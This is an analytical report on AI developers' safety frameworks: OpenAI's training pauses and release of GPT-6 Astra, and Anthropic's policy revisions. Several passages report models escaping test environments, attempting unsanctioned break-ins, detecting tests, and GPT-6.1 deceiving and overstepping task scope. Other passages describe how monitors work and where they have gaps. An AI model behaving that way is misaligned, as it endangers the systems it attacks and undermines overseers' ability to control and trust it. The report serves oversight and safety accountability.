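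Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had reported models escaping their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### Which work OpenAI paused, and why

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, and press reports often did not distinguish between them. Readers can tell most of them apart from OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1.

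| Work | When it stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | To close the weaknesses it had exposed | A limited form of code execution fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | For two weeks after the incident | To strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training | After two weeks, at a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
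| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by August 18 | To set a higher safety and security standard for training environments | August 28 |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls | August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | As each piece of work met the controls; a significant number of workloads were still paused on August 18 |

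Only the August 7 pause followed directly from the Critical threshold. The two-week training pause received more attention, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. But OpenAI attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the pause does not show that a capability threshold can halt training.

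OpenAI's reasons overlapped. It told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its post that day cited both the incident and Astra's test results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported a broader reason from Sam Altman, the chief executive, who said the company had always promised to act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That judgment concerns the company's whole situation and could have led to a pause even if the framework had contained no thresholds.

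OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not said whether it paused most of its frontier training or a small part.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's tests of Astra in early August showed a large advance in programming and cyber ability. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Earlier that week, a member of its technical staff had said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

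Along with the pause, OpenAI required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. When it moved paused work into the new environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. It said in the same post that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's test for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's trusted-access program received it first, and that paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days".

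OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning and two days after the confirmed finding. It had never published a release date for the model, so the actual delay could have been shorter or longer than 27 days. If OpenAI had planned to release it in late August, the threshold delayed it by about a week, but if it had planned a July release, the Hugging Face incident caused part of the delay.

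### The evidence behind the release

OpenAI had to show that Astra would not help malicious users carry out a severe cyberattack or start one on its own. Most of the figures OpenAI published compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges solved in attacks on real software and hardware (226 in total) | 34 | 86 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (10 in total) | 6 | 9 |
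| Programs fully reverse-engineered within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Cyber jailbreak attempts that the model refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident in which the model tried to break into surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |

The first two rows come from Irregular, a security company that tested both models for OpenAI. Its results are weaker evidence for the Critical level than OpenAI's own. Astra solved two and a half times as many of the challenges on real products as Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had allowed it up to 64 assistant agents and many hours of work in those tests, which may explain the difference. Because the threshold requires success against hardened systems, a company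 that wanted to rate Astra High instead of Critical could have relied on Irregular's report.

The refusal figures measure the model without the filters that surround it in the finished product. On this test, about 8.5 percent of jailbreak attempts got past Astra, compared with 41 percent for Sol. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol was bound to do badly. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognize them. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would still get past Astra about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>), so the release depended on the other layers of protection.

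OpenAI tested these layers of safeguards together with the model. Running Astra in just one measured part of the automated search for jailbreaks took computing power equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, also looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

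OpenAI gives only vetted users access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. In one test, Astra had to show that flaws could be exploited, which defenders need to do to decide what to repair first. It completed 2.4 percent of the tasks under standard access and 92 percent under vetted access. Much of the case for release therefore depends on limiting these abilities to vetted users, and on OpenAI's ability to notice if someone steals or misuses a vetted account.

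To limit the danger from the model itself, OpenAI relies mainly on Astra being better aligned and uses monitoring as a second layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop a task, but it does not approve each step beforehand, so the model can take a harmful action before the monitor responds. Some requests that developers send through OpenAI's API carry no lasting identifier, and the monitor cannot link these into one continuous task or pause them.

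Another tester, Apollo Research, was less sure about the alignment results. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo often found signs that Astra had detected it was being tested, and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were little evidence about its alignment either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its own report, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

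Later in September the UK's AI Security Institute published results that contrasted with OpenAI's. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which might make the attacks less worrying, but the institute's Robert Kirk pointed out that its reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two organizations' tests used different situations, so both results can be accurate. Together they suggest that Astra respects limits well in some settings and poorly in others.

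### What the framework required at Critical

OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" of a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra under the old version, which has detailed standards only up to High.

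OpenAI had said it expected to make the update but had not promised to. The update was still missing when Astra arrived, so nobody outside the company knew what a Critical safeguard was supposed to achieve.

It is harder to decide whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training of Astra under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted its largest run, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. If "halt further development" means that all training of such a model must stop until the framework contains a Critical standard, OpenAI did not comply.

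OpenAI could use the framework's text to defend its conduct in two ways. First, the instruction applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until September 1 the company had said only that it could not rule this out. For a model that is only forecast to reach Critical, the framework asks for additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI added in August. Second, the framework requires OpenAI to have "specified" safeguards but does not say that it must publish them. The company could have written an internal standard in August, met it, and been free to continue by the time it confirmed that the model had reached Critical.

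OpenAI has not made either argument in public. Its announcements describe the duty more mildly than the framework does. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that a Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it did not mention a halt. Another passage of the framework likewise requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of a Critical model during development. Fortune reported that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at this threshold, while Axios described a requirement to slow down.

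The defense is plausible as a reading of the words, but it defeats much of the purpose of setting conditions in advance, which is to settle what counts as safe enough before a valuable model is waiting for release. In August 2026 OpenAI chose its Critical safeguards while it was testing Astra against them. On September 1 it said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the attacks named in the threshold, and rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions. It did not say how often they could fail, so although Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have accepted 80 percent.

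OpenAI has not said whether it had a written Critical standard before it restarted the large run, or when its Safety Advisory Group first considered the question. Both facts would help to settle the matter. The company has published a summary of the internal report on safeguards that informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision, but it withheld some details because attackers could use them. That is a good reason to keep parts of the report secret, but the company could still publish the dates.

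OpenAI has started earlier in biology. It has not rated any model Critical in that area, but it is already developing four detailed scenarios for that level. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts and is drawing up a list of possible safeguards. If it publishes a standard before a model reaches the threshold, it will avoid the problem it had with Astra.

### The critics' case

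OpenAI said it slowed down to raise its standards, and then resumed. It argued that its monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of the risks, and that it had taken "the time necessary" to make sure they did.

Some critics think pauses of this length achieve little. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI already had a successor, GPT-6.1, which could be trained largely within a week. If progress is that fast, it argued, "these pauses in training are not going to end up meaning very much". It also found that the evidence did not justify several of OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment and about what the model cannot do.

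The argument about speed is strong if a pause is meant to buy time for society, since two weeks is very little for a government or a hospital that needs to repair its software. It is weaker if the pause is meant to fix particular faults, because the length of a pause doesn't show how well the fixes work. OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its training environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept those improvements when training resumed.

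A short pause may also have been too little to fix the faults. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, told Axios that researchers were concerned because the problem of models acting outside their limits was apparently "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". His account is secondhand, but in late September The Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models as reports of rogue agents mounted. The company then withdrew its next release.

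### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. OpenAI still intended to develop later versions from the same base model.

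This is the only case here in which a developer announced that it would not release a finished model at all because of safety. The reason it gave was the model's behavior. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) explains that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Neither that explanation nor Jackson's account mentions a capability threshold. No public case shows a capability threshold stopping a release outright.

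The framework may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI had said in September that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs a very high standard of alignment, because it could cause severe harm without any malicious user. If the company also considered GPT-6.1 to be Critical, the model's poor alignment results would have counted against judging its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI has not said whether it decided on this basis or whether its leaders simply judged the model unfit for sale.

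Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the release and deserves credit for it. He doubts that the announcement was a way to advertise the model's power, as he expects some people to claim, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and the company cancelled the release on the eve of its annual developer conference. But he objects to OpenAI being the one to decide. It had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and the public had to take its word that it would work on the safety failings without further breaches while building on the same base model.

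## How frameworks are rewritten between releases

Developers write their own frameworks, so they can rewrite one they find too demanding. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions, and OpenAI has published two and announced a third.

Many revisions to these frameworks corrected mistakes or responded to new dangers, but others removed a requirement shortly before it would have applied to a finished model. To judge a revision, a reader needs to know what changed, who approved it and which model the company was about to release.

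### Who can change the text

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its agreement. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so a change could apply to a model released the same day. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps propose changes to the policy, also interprets it and approves decisions on development and release.

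Anthropic keeps all nine versions of its framework on its website. It also provides redlines, copies that mark every change from the previous version, for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of 3.0 would have marked nearly every line, because Anthropic rewrote the whole document. Still, the changelog gives the least detail about that rewrite, which was the largest change. Its entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post, while the entry for 3.4 explains five changes one by one.

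OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the company's framework. In a February 2025 update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would publish a new version later that year with refined thresholds and safeguards. That version, the framework's latest revision, appeared about ten weeks later. The 2023 text is still online, so readers can compare the two.

### Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 2.2

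Version 1.0 contained several exact numbers. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, use 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and leave a sixfold margin between its current model and the next threshold. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without first amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
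- Some of its tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Its tests in one area were not suited to establishing the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it extended the testing interval to six months, stopped specifying tests in advance, and dropped both the sixfold margin and the 1 percent rule.

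Anthropic had good reasons to drop the exact numbers. The three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. But the numbers had also made lapses easy to identify, because anyone with the dates can check whether a company tested its models within three months. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to match the effort it expected from attackers, and a failure to do that is much harder to show.

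In the same version, Anthropic redefined AI Safety Levels to cover only safeguards, rather than both models and safeguards, so that it could match particular protections to particular abilities. It downgraded one threshold, the ability to survive and replicate without human help, to a "checkpoint" that led to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards. It also dropped its ASL-2 commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It added a threshold for AI research and began writing formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

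Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

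The same revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. Anthropic instead promised only to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That is plausible, but a single insider who published stolen weights could also give large numbers of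 people an unguarded model.

### What version 3.0 replaced

The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company has measures in place that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that unconditional commitment nine months later in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026.

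Anthropic explained the change by reviewing which of its hopes for the policy had been met. It thought the policy had largely succeeded in pushing its own staff to build safeguards and in encouraging other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly had not happened, partly because test results near the thresholds were ambiguous and partly because governments had moved slowly.

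The safeguards expected at ASL-4 and above looked as if they might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic's example was SL5, the highest security level in a report by the research organization RAND. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, and RAND had called it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy and rewrote the policy instead.

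| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic promise | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | The company follows its own plans, and promises to delay only in scenarios that depend on its rivals |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Higher ASLs, mostly undefined | A strong argument that the risk is low, recommended for the whole industry |
| Reports | Capability and safeguards reports | A Risk Report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months |
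| Future safety work | No published roadmap | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic now uses the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only as names for safeguards it already has in place. It no longer lists controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid.

For each threshold, the new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For known weapons, the plan and the recommendation are similar. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its recommendation for the industry.

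For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer show that its models would not significantly help malicious employees cause one. That would probably require controls on everyone with access, including the chief executive.

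Anthropic's plan for itself includes ambitious research on security, complete logs of important development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior and better red-teaming. Most of these are tasks, while the recommendation describes a result, so Anthropic could complete the whole plan and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to describe its threat models, the evidence about each model's abilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

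Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also discusses how the case might fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The reports come out on a fixed schedule, so a model can go on sale between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose main risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

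The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, decide what it means for development and release, and then send it to the board and the Trust. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must also approve the report. For this kind of decision, the new policy is stricter than version 2.2, which required only the two executives to agree.

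The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it fell short.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 1, 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. By early April it had also met two easier goals, launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

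These results suggest the Roadmap influences Anthropic's work, but the company chose the goals, and missing one would not have stopped a release.

### From 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Its policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current.

Version 3.1, from April 2, made it explicit that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. It also clarified that AI doubling the rate of progress referred to overall progress in AI capabilities. The wording in 3.0 could also have referred to the productivity of researchers.

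Anthropic called this a minor clarification, but the two readings differ greatly. A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would be well past a doubling of productivity, but Anthropic estimates that it would be only about a tenth of the gain needed to double overall progress.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and refined the rules on analyzing individual models between reports.

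Version 3.4, from July 8, narrowed the threshold for automated research again by specifying that a steady rate of progress does not meet it, even if only AI keeps the rate steady. It also no longer requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic must now share it with at least 200 people and can give the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company said that some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. In return, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version. A report may also now describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the full 30 days in August, when it published a report covering its models as of July 15.

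### OpenAI's second version and the missing third

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, kept the High and Critical levels and removed low and medium. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance. Removing the lower levels had little direct effect on releases, because a medium score had never blocked one. But readers could no longer see a model move from low to medium before it reached a level that required action.

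Removing persuasion was a bigger change. Under the beta, OpenAI could not have released a model that scored high in persuasion even with safeguards in place. Version 2 has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal requirements, does cover "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI still monitors for manipulation, but the framework sets no tiers for it because the company thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

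The beta also had a separate category for dangers that nobody had yet identified. In version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify a path from the model to severe harm, which rules out unknown dangers. Other changes mainly made the text more precise. For example, OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk included severe harm to "many individuals", and version 2 changed this to thousands.

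On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced another revision, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the settings in which they work. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. That understates how much OpenAI had changed the document in 2025.

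The July break-in at Hugging Face had exposed a weakness that new thresholds alone would not fix. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that decides how closely to monitor a model by estimating its capabilities will monitor it too little whenever the estimate is too low.

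By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published the new version. When it rated Astra Critical on September 1, it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. A November post described OpenAI's safeguards from training to release but did not replace the framework.

In the meantime, OpenAI has announced new rules in blog posts. For example, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is stricter than anything in the framework about short internal tests, so OpenAI's practice has improved faster than the framework. But readers must now piece together the company's commitments from several documents, and blog posts have no version numbers or changelogs to show when a rule has changed.

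OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may make it harder for the company to weaken its thresholds. It repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks almost word for word, as "Tier 3", and is the company's official framework under California law. If OpenAI loosened the wording in the Preparedness Framework, it would have to either change the legal document too or explain why the two differed.

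### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind has mostly made its framework more specific. The first version let the company choose safeguards case by case. The 2025 framework clearly tightened this by making general release depend on an accepted safety case. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply weak commitments to some less capable models that the framework had not previously covered.

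### Tighter, looser or clearer

The main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI went in both directions, often within the same version. A dash means the version made no major change of that kind.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified or reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Threshold for AI research; formal reports | Longer testing interval; no fixed margin; self-replication only a checkpoint | Meaning of ASL |
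| Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold for state weapons programs | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for AI research split in two |
| Anthropic 2.2 | – | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | – |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports; public Roadmap | No unconditional commitment to pause; no higher ASLs | Company plans separated from industry recommendations |
| Anthropic 3.1 | – | – | Doubling refers to overall progress; freedom to pause |
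| Anthropic 3.2 | More powers for the Trust | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.3 | – | – | Threshold for new weapons; rules on analyses between reports |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Redactions disclosed | Fewer employees receive the full report; reports may be 30 days out of date | Steady progress does not count |
| OpenAI 2 | Each safeguard assessed separately | No thresholds for persuasion or unknown dangers; marginal-risk clause | Size of severe harm; two levels instead of four |

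Anthropic has mainly tightened its rules on what it must report and who reviews it, and loosened its rules on when it must stop. Outsiders now learn more about the company's reasoning than they did in 2023, but have less basis for predicting what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

In both 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic chose the reading that made its threshold for automated research harder to reach, so the last column is less neutral than it looks. Each choice fits Anthropic's stated aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, and neither overrode clear earlier wording. But together they ruled out two kinds of evidence that readers might have expected to count, while the company's models were getting close to the threshold.

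### Changes made shortly before a release

Version 2.2 is the clearest case of a company loosening a rule just before it applied. Anthropic published it on May 14, 2025, and eight days later released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed ASL-3 security. Under the old footnote, Anthropic would have had to protect Opus 4 against a wider group of insiders. It has not said whether its security would have met that standard.

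Version 2.1 came about seven weeks before the release of Opus 4. If Anthropic had kept its promise to plan one level ahead, it would have needed to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it was developing a model for ASL-3. It might have done so in time, so the old promise would not necessarily have delayed Opus 4.

The timing of version 3.0 is harder to interpret. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required a written case about the risk from misaligned models, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. The real obstacle was the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of progress, because it required safeguards beyond ASL-3, which the company had not defined.

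Later that year, Anthropic reached the corresponding threshold in version 3. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on the abilities of its existing models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold by itself.

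The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so the same evidence might not have crossed the old one. If it had, Anthropic would have had to define and build stronger safeguards or stop training and deploying the models concerned. The rewrite came more than eight months before this finding, so it was not a last-minute exemption for a particular model, but it did remove a requirement that Anthropic had said it might be unable to meet.

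Version 3.4 came one week before July 15, the date the August Risk Report covered. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by that date, even under the narrower wording.

Revisions can innocently come just before releases, because staff read a rule most closely, and notice its mistakes, when they first have to apply it. But that is also when a company learns how burdensome the rule will be, while it can still change it. Anthropic's procedure has no waiting period for looser rules. Adding one would help with this problem, and stricter rules could still apply at once. With a 90-day delay, the exclusion in version 2.2 would have taken effect on August 12, 2025, and Opus 4 would have come out under the old rule.

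### Whether version 3.0 broke a promise

Version 3.0 divided people who follow these policies closely. Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong objected, and GovAI, a research organization, gave it a mixed review. The dispute resumed in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organizers cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

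Anthropic can point out that it never promised to keep the text unchanged, and it says it always intended the policy to be a living document. It changed the policy openly, published its reasons and kept the ASL-3 safeguards that its models already required. It also did so before its models reached the levels for which it doubted it could build the safeguards. If it had instead kept the old promise but defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, the policy would have looked stricter but protected less.

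These points show that Anthropic did not violate its policy by rewriting it, but they do less to answer the charge that it broke its word. When the company introduced version 1.0, it said the policy's most notable part was the commitment to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. The main reason it gave for version 3.0 was that it might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels on its own, which is the situation in which the old policy would have required it to stop. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected Anthropic to revise its tests and controls as it learned more, but to keep the commitment to pause. Anthropic encouraged this expectation when it wrote in the changelog for version 2.0 that the more flexible policy maintained that commitment.

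Other people may also have made decisions based on such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He argues that this pressures other companies to adopt the same practices. If promises attract staff and influence rivals in this way, a company that withdraws one has already received some of its benefits.

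Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the company's judgment, which has taken over part of the old commitment's role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial sacrifice, but calls some of its other actions "deeply disappointing". In his view, people who think Anthropic's approaches can solve the problems of AI safety have reason to be fairly hopeful about the company, while those who think the problems go well beyond its methods do not. The hopeful may accept a policy that leaves the decision to pause with Anthropic's leaders, but the others have more reason to want a rule that binds those leaders even when they believe it is safe to continue.

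Anthropic did pause later in November 2026, though its policy no longer unconditionally committed it to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back a model without a binding rule. But the pause applies to general release, while the commitment in version 2.2 also covered training. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

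Anthropic may eventually write some of these steps into its policy, since Amodei hopes to formalize the company's voluntary measures over time. He also proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also promises in its October Roadmap a policy framework on the pace of AI development, to accompany rules on releasing dangerous models.

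## Whether commitments made in advance hold under competition

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it did not want to stop while its rivals kept going. Any developer that makes such a promise may face the same choice. The developer makes the promise before the dangerous model exists but has to act on it afterward, when other companies may be about to release something similar.

### Reasons for and against deciding early

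A developer can judge a risk more impartially before it has a product to sell. By September 11, 2026, eight days after Astra's release, heavy use of the model had strained OpenAI's computing capacity, and the company had temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). An executive deciding whether such a model is safe enough knows what a delay would cost, and the people who built it want credit for it. A few years earlier, the same people could have discussed what protection the model would need without anyone losing money or prestige.

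Committing in advance also gives staff a deadline. Protection against jailbreaks takes work from the engineers who run the product, the staff who handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, and the partners who sell the model on their own platforms. All of them have other priorities, and a published requirement gives them a shared reason to finish. It also gives outsiders a promise to compare with the company's conduct, which they would not have if the company decided each case as it came.

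The main argument against early rules is that the people who write them know too little. When Anthropic downgraded its self-replication threshold in 2024, it explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. If a model had reached the threshold before then, Anthropic would have had to build expensive protections against a danger that it later decided did not require them.

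Such a mistake can make a company less safe. Security engineers who spend a year on one very demanding requirement cannot spend it on a dozen smaller improvements, and colleagues who see a burdensome rule achieve little may resist the next one.

Most of these errors concern details, such as which tests to run or which controls to install. A developer needs much less technical knowledge to decide who must prove that a model is safe and whether to wait if nobody can. It makes sense to settle those questions early and revise the details later, although the promise to wait is also the hardest to keep.

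### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but not the best one to follow later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build. Similarly, the promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could use it freely.

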